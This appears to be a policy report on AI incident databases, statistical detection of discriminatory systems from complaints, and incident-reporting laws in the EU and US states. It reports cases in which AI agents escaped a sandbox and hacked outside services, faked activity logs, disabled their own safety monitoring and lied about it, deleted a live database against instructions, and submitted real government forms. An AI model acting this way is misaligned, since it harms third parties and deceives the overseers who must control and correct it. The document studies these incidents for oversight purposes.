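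The missing records are unlikely to be spread evenly. Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and stories in English. They expect it to under-represent harm to marginalised groups, harm inside private organisations and harm that looks like ordinary administration. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to US investors, raises a similar concern that large, English-speaking AI companies are over-represented.

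This affects both kinds of fairness. A welfare office that wrongly cuts off people's benefits is less likely to make the news than a robotaxi crash. If a country with few reporters has almost no recorded incidents, its own government or others may conclude that it has no problem.

### How reliable are the records?

Even when a database includes an incident, the record may contain little that an engineer could use. Paeth and colleagues found in 2024 that reports of crashes involving the same model of self-driving car often lacked the technical details needed to distinguish the crashes. Journalists also combine separate events into one story, and database editors cannot always separate them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold high-level information, which is enough to sort incidents into broad types. Developers and the companies that use their models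 keep the detailed logs.

Labels are also incomplete. According to Sidhu and colleagues, no taxonomy covers all of the AI Incident Database's records. The MIT tracker uses a language model to classify incidents instead, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested this approach by having two expert reviewers and eight models each classify ten incidents. The two reviewers' agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their agreement on the risk levels in the EU AI Act was 0.56, while four of the eight models agreed with the experts' final answers less often than chance would predict.

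After the team rewrote the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the human level of agreement on all five taxonomies. This is encouraging because the task is too large for volunteers. But the team tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the test. Matching the human level on severity is also a weak test, because two experts often judge severity differently. The same disagreement affects any chart of "severe" AI incidents by year.

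The choice of sources can change a result just as much. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, gathered 602 candidate reports about AI agents and merged duplicates to leave 487 records. In 336 of these, a generative AI system itself took the action. Of those 336, 24 per cent involved real harm rather than a demonstration that harm was possible. When the researchers excluded the ten websites that supplied the most records, the figure rose to 40 per cent. They warn against reading either number as the risk of using an agent, since security researchers publish many demonstrations and few accidents.

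Companies' own monitoring has gaps, as press coverage does. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. These were operational failures, so the figure may not apply to discrimination or self-harm. I would expect monitors to do worse there, because an unfair rejection doesn't set off an alarm the way a crashed server does.

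### Incidents that no developer sees

The reporting laws in California and New York require developers of frontier models to report incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this leaves out a growing share of the danger. Their main example is a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download could power a worm, a program that copies itself from device to device. This worm could also adapt its strategy as it spread.

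A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see what users do with it. When people download an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, and run it on their own machines, the developer cannot see how they use it and so has nothing to report. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that build and run products on a model.

Matias and Zhang also object to using the money and computing power spent on training to decide which models to regulate. A small model with access to a company's payments can do more damage than a large one that only answers questions. They would instead look at how much an agent can do without approval, where it works and which tools it has. They note that by early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for agents, and that half of the downloads were of tools designed for unconstrained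 environments.

They argue for independent reporting partly because, in their view, New York's law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting. They want reporting to be less burdensome and to come with strong rules on conflicts of interest. They also say that some training methods reward models for misleading the people who test or investigate them, and that this problem has no reliable remedy. Finally, they call for common standards for incident reports and the analysis that follows, because disclosures will be hard to trust without them.

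The worm was a demonstration, so it shows that such an incident is possible but not how often one happens. Extending the reporting duty to everyone who runs an agent would also cover many small firms with no safety staff and produce many minor reports. The argument about visibility is harder to answer. If a worm ran on downloaded models, its victims would see an intrusion, but no developer could recognise the attack as its own the way OpenAI did in July.

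Public databases already accept reports from outsiders, but they are not well designed for incidents involving AI agents. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after its user repeatedly told it to change nothing. To prevent a repeat, an engineer would want to know what permissions the agent had and which safeguard failed. Kumar and colleagues found that none of the four main incident databases consistently requires these details. Their own registry does, but it excludes deepfakes and audits of biased outputs, so it could not replace the general databases.

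### What people use the databases for

McGregor lists central banks, intergovernmental bodies, companies and teachers among the AI Incident Database's users. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), researchers have used the database to assess ethical risks in healthcare, cybersecurity and automated hiring. Charts from the MIT tracker have appeared in *Time* magazine and the 2026 *World Disasters Report*. The OECD used AIM's data to track how media attention shifts between subjects such as child safety, privacy and cyberattacks.

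Kumar and colleagues used their registry to check whether InjecAgent, a safety test for AI agents, resembles real failures. All 1,054 of its test cases involve an attacker, but the registry held 92 failures that involved no attacker. A developer whose agent passed InjecAgent would still not know whether it was prone to accidents like the one at Replit.

None of these uses has been shown to reduce harm. The AI Incident Database aims to make repeat incidents less likely, and a developer who reads about the Replit case and restricts an agent's permissions may well prevent one. To demonstrate this effect, researchers would have to compare developers who used the records with similar developers who did not, and measure how often each group's systems later hurt someone. The databases cannot provide that rate, and Kumar and colleagues state that their database cannot show whether a safeguard works.

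## Finding unfair treatment that no single report shows

Public databases miss a lot of discrimination because the people it affects often don't know it happened. Suppose a hiring tool accepts 30 per cent of qualified men and 24 per cent of equally qualified women. If 1,000 qualified women apply, the tool rejects 760 of them, 60 more than it would at the men's rate. None of the 760 can tell whether she is one of the 60, and neither can a journalist who interviews her. The bias appears only when someone compares the two groups, and often only the employer has the figures to do that.

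### Counting complaints by group

An authority that cannot get those figures may still be able to learn something from complaints. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, set out a statistical method for doing so:

1. The authority picks one system, such as a bank's loan model, and finds out what share of the people it scores belongs to each group. Groups can overlap, so a woman of 30 may count among women, among people in their thirties, and among women in their thirties.
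2. People who think the system has treated them badly file complaints and give their age, sex or other relevant characteristics.
3. After each new complaint, the authority compares every group's share of the complaints with its share of the people scored.
4. It raises an alarm if a group is over-represented by more than a chosen factor, β, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

For each group, then, the authority is testing whether

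share of complaints > β × share of people scored.

Repeating an ordinary significance test after every complaint will eventually produce a false alarm, even if the system is perfectly fair, and testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. Dai and colleagues therefore limit the chance of *ever* wrongly flagging *any* group as over-represented. In their trials the limit is 10 per cent, which they divide equally among the groups.

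They propose two kinds of test. The counting test adds up a group's complaints and raises an alarm when the total is far enough above the expected number. The threshold is set higher to allow for repeated checks, which make false alarms more likely. The betting test tracks an imaginary gambler who bets that the group is over-represented. The gambler can't expect to profit if the group isn't over-represented, so large winnings are evidence that it is.

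### Forty complaints out of a hundred

Suppose a group makes up 20 per cent of the people a system scores but files 40 of the first 100 complaints. If the system treats everyone alike and everyone is equally willing to complain, the expected number from the group is 20, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. Forty is five standard deviations above the expected number, and the binomial probability of 40 or more is about one in 280,000.

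An authority that checked only this group, and only once, could raise an alarm at 26 complaints and keep the risk of a false alarm below 10 per cent. With β set to 1, the strict version of the counting test requires 39 complaints, because it allows for a check after every complaint. If the authority is watching 29 groups, the threshold rises to 43, so 40 complaints are no longer enough.

The betting test does better here. Suppose the gambler starts with $1 and bets so that each complaint from the group multiplies the money by 1.4 and each complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If the group files a fifth of complaints, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler can expect no profit. After 40 complaints from the group and 60 from others, the gambler has 1.4⁴⁰ × 0.9⁶⁰, or about $1,258. With 29 groups, the alarm sounds at $290, because the chance of ever reaching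 that sum in a fair game is at most one in 290. (The researchers' version also adjusts the size of the bet after each complaint.)

Neither test can show why the group complains more. Suppose the system treats everyone alike, but members of this group are twice as likely as others to complain about a bad decision. The group's expected share of complaints is then (0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8) = one third. The authority would expect 33 complaints from the group, and it would see 40 or more about one time in ten. If the system instead harmed the group twice as often and everyone were equally willing to complain, the figures would be the same, so collecting more complaints would not separate the two explanations.

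Complaint counts can also miss unfair treatment, and this error may do more damage. If the system harms the group twice as often but its members are half as likely to complain, they file 20 of every 100 complaints, the same share as if the system were fair and everyone were equally likely to complain. People who fear the authorities, or who don't know that software scored them, could easily be less likely to complain.

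Dai and colleagues make the assumption explicit. A group's over-representation among complaints equals its risk of harm multiplied by its tendency to report, each relative to the average. If a group is over-represented by a factor of at least 1.75, and reports at most 1.25 times as readily as average, its risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The authority has to estimate the 1.25 from something other than the complaints, perhaps by surveying people who did not complain.

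### Trials on vaccines and mortgages

The researchers first tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects. Later studies had established that young men were at most risk, so the researchers checked how soon the tests would have detected this in 2021. They ran the tests on the reports in their original order, with 29 groups by age and sex and β set to 2.

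| Test | Men aged 18–29 flagged after | Boys and men aged 12–17 flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, approximate version | 34 reports (22 February) | 256 reports (10 May) |
| Counting, strict version | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |
| Betting | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |

The younger group came later partly because US regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. The approximate version is fast, but it protects against false alarms only when there are many reports. The results are encouraging, although the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

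The second trial is closer to the problem of AI discrimination. It used 2019 data on about 183,000 people whom three large US mortgage lenders had turned down, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Journalists had already found racial disparities in the national data. The researchers wanted to know whether complaints could reveal which groups the lenders disproportionately refused despite the applicants' healthy debt-to-income ratios. They had no real complaints, so they simulated them.

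In the most favourable simulation, 90 per cent of rejected applicants with healthy finances complained, compared with 10 per cent of those who were struggling. With β at 1.2, the betting test needed 638 complaints on average to flag a group. The true risk of the first group it flagged averaged 1.70 times that of the whole population. With β at 1.8, the test needed about 16,400 complaints, and the strict counting test never raised an alarm within 40,000 complaints in 100 runs.

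The researchers also simulated the opposite pattern, in which struggling applicants were the most likely to complain. With β at 1.6, the approximate counting test raised an alarm after 271 complaints on average, but the first group it flagged was mostly people who complain a lot, with an average risk only 1.05 times that of the population. The 10 per cent limit would not prevent this, because it applies to mistakes about who is over-represented among complainants, not about who suffers harm.

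The method is also slower to detect harm to small minorities. If a system harms two groups to the same degree, both tests will probably flag the larger one first.

### Who would do the counting?

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) say they know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. They compare two American systems to show that collecting complaints is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must reply. Academics have found worrying patterns in the pooled complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted. Staff at VAERS, the vaccine reporting system, look for side effects that appear unusually often, and have found several that way.

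Who runs the reporting system also matters. A developer can see how its product changed and can fix it, but it can also ignore the results. An outside body can apply legal or media pressure, but it may know little beyond what the complaints contain. It also needs to know the make-up of everyone the AI scored, and the only one with that information may be a bank or employer reluctant to share it.

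An international body could detect a bias sooner by combining evidence about the same model from many countries. Each country would first have to make its own comparison between groups, because complaints from different countries can't simply be added up. A group may be 20 per cent of applicants in one country and 2 per cent in another, and people's readiness to complain will also differ.

### What the rights instruments require

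The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, but that clause has proved difficult to turn into a test. In September 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower reading. According to *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, companies would have to report only breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. The examples include discriminatory recruitment tools and credit scoring that excludes people with names from certain regions.

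This reading would spare companies from reporting every disputed rejection. But a company can recognise large-scale discrimination only by comparing groups, so one that never does may never learn it has something to report. The European Commission's draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), also quote the Act's separate category of "widespread infringement". This category is closer to how discrimination works because it covers breaches of EU law that have harmed, or are likely to harm, "the collective interests of individuals".

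The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join it (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties must take measures to ensure that AI systems respect equality. They must also give people an effective way to complain to an authority, and monitor AI systems for effects on human rights. Within two years, and periodically after that, they must report to the other parties on what they have done to apply the treaty. The treaty also encourages parties to exchange information about AI's effects "as appropriate", but none of these provisions requires anyone to report an incident.

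The treaty binds companies less strictly than governments. A party can apply the treaty's obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU says it will apply the obligations through the AI Act. Equality bodies are public institutions that work against discrimination, often by helping people who have experienced it. Their European network, Equinet (2024), regretted that the text did not fully align private companies' activities with human rights.

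The treaty had 21 signatories by September 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Uruguay. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The treaty is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states (*Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Kris Yotam's wiki). The EU is not a member state, so all three are still missing.

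UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has the widest membership of the three. Its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. But according to AlgeriaTech, a news site, the Recommendation creates no legal obligations, so it cannot compel a government or company to report an incident. Of the three instruments, only the EU's requires incident reports.

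### One system or two?

One argument for a single international system covering both fairness and safety is that both can depend on the same kind of evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. The company withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues suggest that social media served as a reporting system because so many people posted about the same fault. They add that posts about a failure affecting only a small group might never have spread this way. A proper complaints system could find both widespread failures and those limited to a small group.

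Some failures are both safety problems and equality problems. A volunteer study of YouTube's recommendations found that they disproportionately served videos that users regretted watching, and that people who did not speak English were the worst affected. A safety office might record the harmful videos but miss the difference between languages, while an equality office might do the opposite.

One argument for separate systems is that some incidents are more urgent than others. Intruders can move from one server to another within hours, while a biased lending model may have been in use for years before anyone has enough complaints to test. The EU AI Act reflects some of this difference. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, but 15 days for most other serious incidents that don't involve a death. If the same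 small staff handled both kinds of case, they would probably keep postponing the discrimination cases.

To show that a hiring tool treated them unfairly, a rejected applicant may need a lawyer and someone to establish how it treated thousands of other applicants. Equality bodies already do this kind of work, and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a report for the Council of Europe, makes recommendations to them and to human rights monitors. Sidhu and colleagues note that a European Commission reporting template asks narrowly about harm to users. The user of a hiring tool is the employer, so the template could miss harm to applicants.

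Separate systems may also be easier to negotiate. Two governments that disagree about what counts as discrimination can still agree to warn each other about an AI agent that is hacking into hospital computers. The danger is that they would build the warning system and never build the one for detecting discrimination.

Leaving companies to decide what to report would not protect fairness under either arrangement. *Whose Risks Count?* found that companies' filings for US investors covered the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and attacks, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. The filings did cover some discrimination, which the paper links to victims' ability to hold companies to account. Companies may report differently to other audiences, but the pattern suggests that they pay most attention to harms that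 could cost them money.

It would probably be better for a security team and a separate team of equality specialists to use the same set of records. The same product can be both biased and insecure, so both teams need to identify it by the same name and version. The security team could then act on a single alarming report, while the equality specialists tested complaints as they accumulated. The shared form would have to collect information that the security team has little use for. Dai and colleagues could not check the VAERS vaccine reports for racial differences because the reports did not include race or ethnicity.

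## Making companies report incidents to governments

The developer of an AI model usually has the best records of what went wrong, because the logs are on its servers. Several governments have passed laws that require developers to report some of this information. As of December 2026, the duties in force are narrow, and the US federal government is asking for reports that no federal statute clearly requires.

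### Who must report, and by when

The EU AI Act has separate reporting duties for AI systems and for the models inside them. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as tools for recruitment or credit scoring. A company that sells one of these systems normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", the Act's category for breaches that harm people's collective interests. Discrimination by a recruitment tool in several countries could therefore have to be reported sooner than a fatal accident. According to the law firm Freshfields, the report goes to the market surveillance authority, the product regulator, of the country where the incident occurred.

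Article 73 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review (July 2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The European Commission's draft guidance describes Article 73 as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. The delay leaves authorities without it for at least another year.

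Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which is already in force, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't set a number of days, but the general-purpose AI Code of Practice does. Developers can sign this voluntary document to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They have five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web. A developer that doesn't yet know everything can file what it has and record what is missing. It must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life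 Institute (2025), a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to the Office needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the developer learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

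According to METR, an AI research nonprofit, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois has a law, SB 315, with the same deadline and start date. Both use essentially California's definition of a critical safety incident, so they will make companies report the same few events sooner. The think tank CSIS points out another weakness of RAISE in *Toward a Federal Framework*. Unlike most comparable rules, it doesn't protect whistleblowers, so an employee who thinks the company is wrongly withholding an incident would have to look for protection elsewhere.

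### One incident on the calendar

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 a Californian developer discovers that an agent has escaped its control and permanently disabled a French city's ambulance dispatch system. A patient has died waiting for an ambulance, and the agent is still active on other servers. The agent runs on the developer's newest frontier model, which is sold in the EU, and the developer has signed the Code of Practice.

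| Latest time to report | Rule | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | SB 53: 24 hours, because more people could die | Police or another suitable authority |
| Wednesday 3 March | EU Code: two days, for critical infrastructure | EU AI Office |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | RAISE: 72 hours | New York State |
| Tuesday 16 March | SB 53: 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
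| Wednesday 31 March | EU Code: update four weeks after a report on 3 March | EU AI Office |

The table doesn't include a French regulator. Article 73 would require a report to one within two days if the dispatch software counted as high-risk, but it doesn't apply in March 2027. The developer might choose to send its 24-hour report to the French police. California can pass reports on to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but SB 53 doesn't mention foreign governments.

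If the ambulance reaches the patient in time and nobody is hurt, the Californian and New York deadlines probably don't apply, because the two states' shared definition counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The European deadline still applies because the dispatch system is still out of action.

The deadlines also depend on when the developer discovers the incident. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers the March incident in June has until late June to report it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, wants to discourage companies from not looking for incidents. Its *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* would require developers to keep reasonable procedures for detecting them.

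### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

On 10 August 2026, state legislators held a hearing on the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told them that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

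The breach didn't kill or injure anyone and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage, so the only clause of the definition it could meet is the one about a model that deceives its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The law's exclusion is narrower than that, because it covers only deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking.

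In late August, after the hearing, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported that some of the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. But the law counts deception only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI thinks no developer can judge with confidence. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and public data do not confirm whether the model that did most of the hacking was above that threshold.

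So the officials' answer was defensible, but another lawyer could have reached a different one. Under SB 53, the developer's lawyer considers the question first. Governor Gavin Newsom responded in September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). According to LawAI, the order directs officials to recommend a new definition that covers loss of control like that seen at Hugging Face. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

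### Did OpenAI have to tell the EU?

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. It is less clear whether the company was required to, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) examines that question in detail.

Article 55 uses the definition of a serious incident from the part of the Act about AI systems. Of the harms in that definition, only serious harm to property could plausibly fit the breach, and "property" there seems to mean physical objects. So the Act, read literally, did not require a report. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, neither of which is binding, both add serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition. These seem to include attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, since the guidelines mention "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of a secure environment, and the Code addresses hacking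 by models.

The other difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI never released the model most responsible for the incident. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, the day before an agent obtained working credentials for Hugging Face. Since the definition covers incidents to which a model leads "directly or indirectly", Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement was enough to bring the whole incident under the Act, including the unreleased model's role.

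Their argument is persuasive for July, but only because Sol happened to be released. If only unreleased models had taken part, a company could have read the Act as requiring nothing. OpenAI may already read it narrowly. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. Bastians and Herbosch write that OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office and has not said whether it reported the breach of the Australian health portal.

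The EU AI Office judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and then sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Euronews story, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), describes the breaches by the two companies' agents as the first test of the rules. Lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

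The Commission would not say when OpenAI sent the report on the German wiki, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the legal standard of "without undue delay". JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that the Commission has opened confidential channels through which employees and users can report suspected violations themselves.

### Twenty visa applications and the US federal response

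In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted forms to the US State Department. According to Hoefer, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, it found the real form on the department's live website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

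Under SB 53, this incident would almost certainly not be reportable, since nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic. But the White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, responded quickly, saying that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and promptly fix any damage. At its first formal meeting later that month, the task force assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to set up a channel for companies to report hacks, breaches and similar events.

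A day later, three federal agencies (the standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency) published voluntary practices for developers to share information about control incidents, where an agent acts without instructions and gets past its controls. Developers can also report near misses, which the agencies define as events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. An event does not count as a control incident if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. The task force also wants to hear about jailbreaks, where a user uses prompts to get a model to bypass its safeguards.

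Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like the sort of event the agencies have in mind. So the United States now has a definition that covers cases like this one, but it doesn't oblige anyone to report them, and the state laws that require companies to report incidents leave such cases out. Despite the wording "must immediately disclose", Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires a company to report a breakout, and Hoefer mentions no penalty for ignoring the task force.

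California could give the federal practices some legal force. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's own reporting rules, if its standards are about as strict or stricter. A developer that chooses the substitute and then fails to follow it breaks California law. However, it is doubtful that voluntary guidance could be strict enough to qualify.

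### What companies disclose by choice

These laws did not require the disclosure of most of what the public knows about agents' misbehaviour in 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) counted 19 cases that OpenAI had published by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Four days later, OpenAI described two more. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. That denial is close to what SB 53's deception clause describes, although OpenAI would still have had to decide whether it increased catastrophic risk.

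Voluntary disclosure can be slow. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the department heard in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, though Anthropic was unaware of the tip for nearly all of that time. Google, by contrast, told the public almost two months after its Gemini model hacked three companies, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI has apologised for waiting to finish its own investigation before telling Australia about the health portal, and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

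A reporting deadline would have helped in the Australian case and perhaps in Google's, but hardly in Philadelphia, where the problem was detection.

Companies also share information with each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorised access to their models, and worrying new capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats these exchanges as a separate channel from formal reports to governments. That makes sense, because a rival that runs similar agents needs to know about a flaw right away, while a regulator may need a fuller account in a week.

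### Reporting duties in other countries

Most governments have no frontier developer within their borders. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines how such governments regulate general-purpose AI. It compares the legal provisions of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, on assessing risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents.

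Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on at least three of the four subjects, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. The reporting duties mostly come from older regimes for other industries and apply to the businesses those regimes already covered. For example, a bank might have to tell its financial regulator about a failure of its chatbot, while the foreign company that built the underlying model doesn't have to tell anyone. Schwab and colleagues also found the gaps that others have found in California's law, such as no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. This suggests that the gaps don't depend on whether there is a powerful AI industry at home.

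Some of these governments are trying to regulate the developers themselves. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers in the sample. It is uncertain how much leverage they have over these companies and how much help they can expect from the EU. Schwab and colleagues relay an argument that developers can sell the same model everywhere but give full EU-grade documentation only to Europe, because producing a less complete version for other countries costs little. Others reply that the Code of Practice makes companies change the model itself, which benefits every country. They could both be right, since safety improvements to a model reach every country where it is sold, while incident reports go only to authorities that can demand them.

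*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a wider survey for the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed the readiness of 24 countries on 22 indicators. It also found few countries with relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses (fewer than 30 per cent, so seven at most). The grades use public information up to the end of August 2026, so they would miss a confidential arrangement between a government and a developer, and they predate the American practices of October. Qiao and colleagues also warn against reading the grades as a ranking.

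### Should reporting be compulsory?

Under a purely voluntary system, most reports come from companies that are already inclined to be open. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were then the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment, and that others may have had escapes they did not disclose. Google and Meta have since had cases of their own. A duty to report holds all companies to the same standard, at least if someone can detect those that fail to report.

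Compulsory reporting also has drawbacks. The law has to define an incident, and lawyers will look for what the definition leaves out. A company facing a fine may also report only what the law requires. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed combining compulsory reports with voluntary ones and reports from citizens. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine safety-critical industries, also considers how compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. That combination suits AI well, because severe incidents are too important to leave to voluntary reporting and nobody can yet write a complete list of the unusual ones.

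### Secrecy and publication

California exempts its incident reports from public records requests. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of them each year. If almost no event meets the reporting threshold, a summary might cover only two incidents, for example, and could either identify the companies or give readers very little information.

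Some secrecy is justified, because a report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed, and a company will write more frankly if it doesn't expect the report to be published. But LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't authorise officials to share a report even with other developers exposed to the same failure. That protects only the company that filed it. Officials could share the technical lesson quickly without naming the company, then publish a fuller account once the flaw is fixed. The case for publishing is stronger when the report concerns discrimination, because people rejected by an unfair hiring tool can't complain or claim compensation unless they learn that it was unfair, and publishing the finding doesn't help hackers.

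### Penalties and safe harbour

The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incomplete information or none. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the same maximum for failing to report under the AI Act, and adds that companies may face civil claims from users.

A company that is tempted to hide an incident can weigh these sums against the cost of owning up. Take a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, which faces a fine of up to €300 million for hiding an incident. Suppose that reporting it would cost €40 million in lawsuits and lost business. If the developer hides the incident and someone finds out, it pays both amounts, €340 million. When *p* is the probability of discovery, hiding is cheaper if

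*p* × 340 < 40,

that is, if the chance of discovery is below about 12 per cent. A safe harbour, which protects those who report early and candidly from some penalties, lowers the cost of reporting. If it cut that cost to €10 million, hiding would pay only when the chance of discovery was below about 3 per cent. Doubling the fine to €600 million would have a weaker effect and bring the figure down to about 6 per cent. These are invented numbers, and real companies also care about their reputation and about not hurting people. But they do show why a large fine achieves little when outsiders rarely discover anything.

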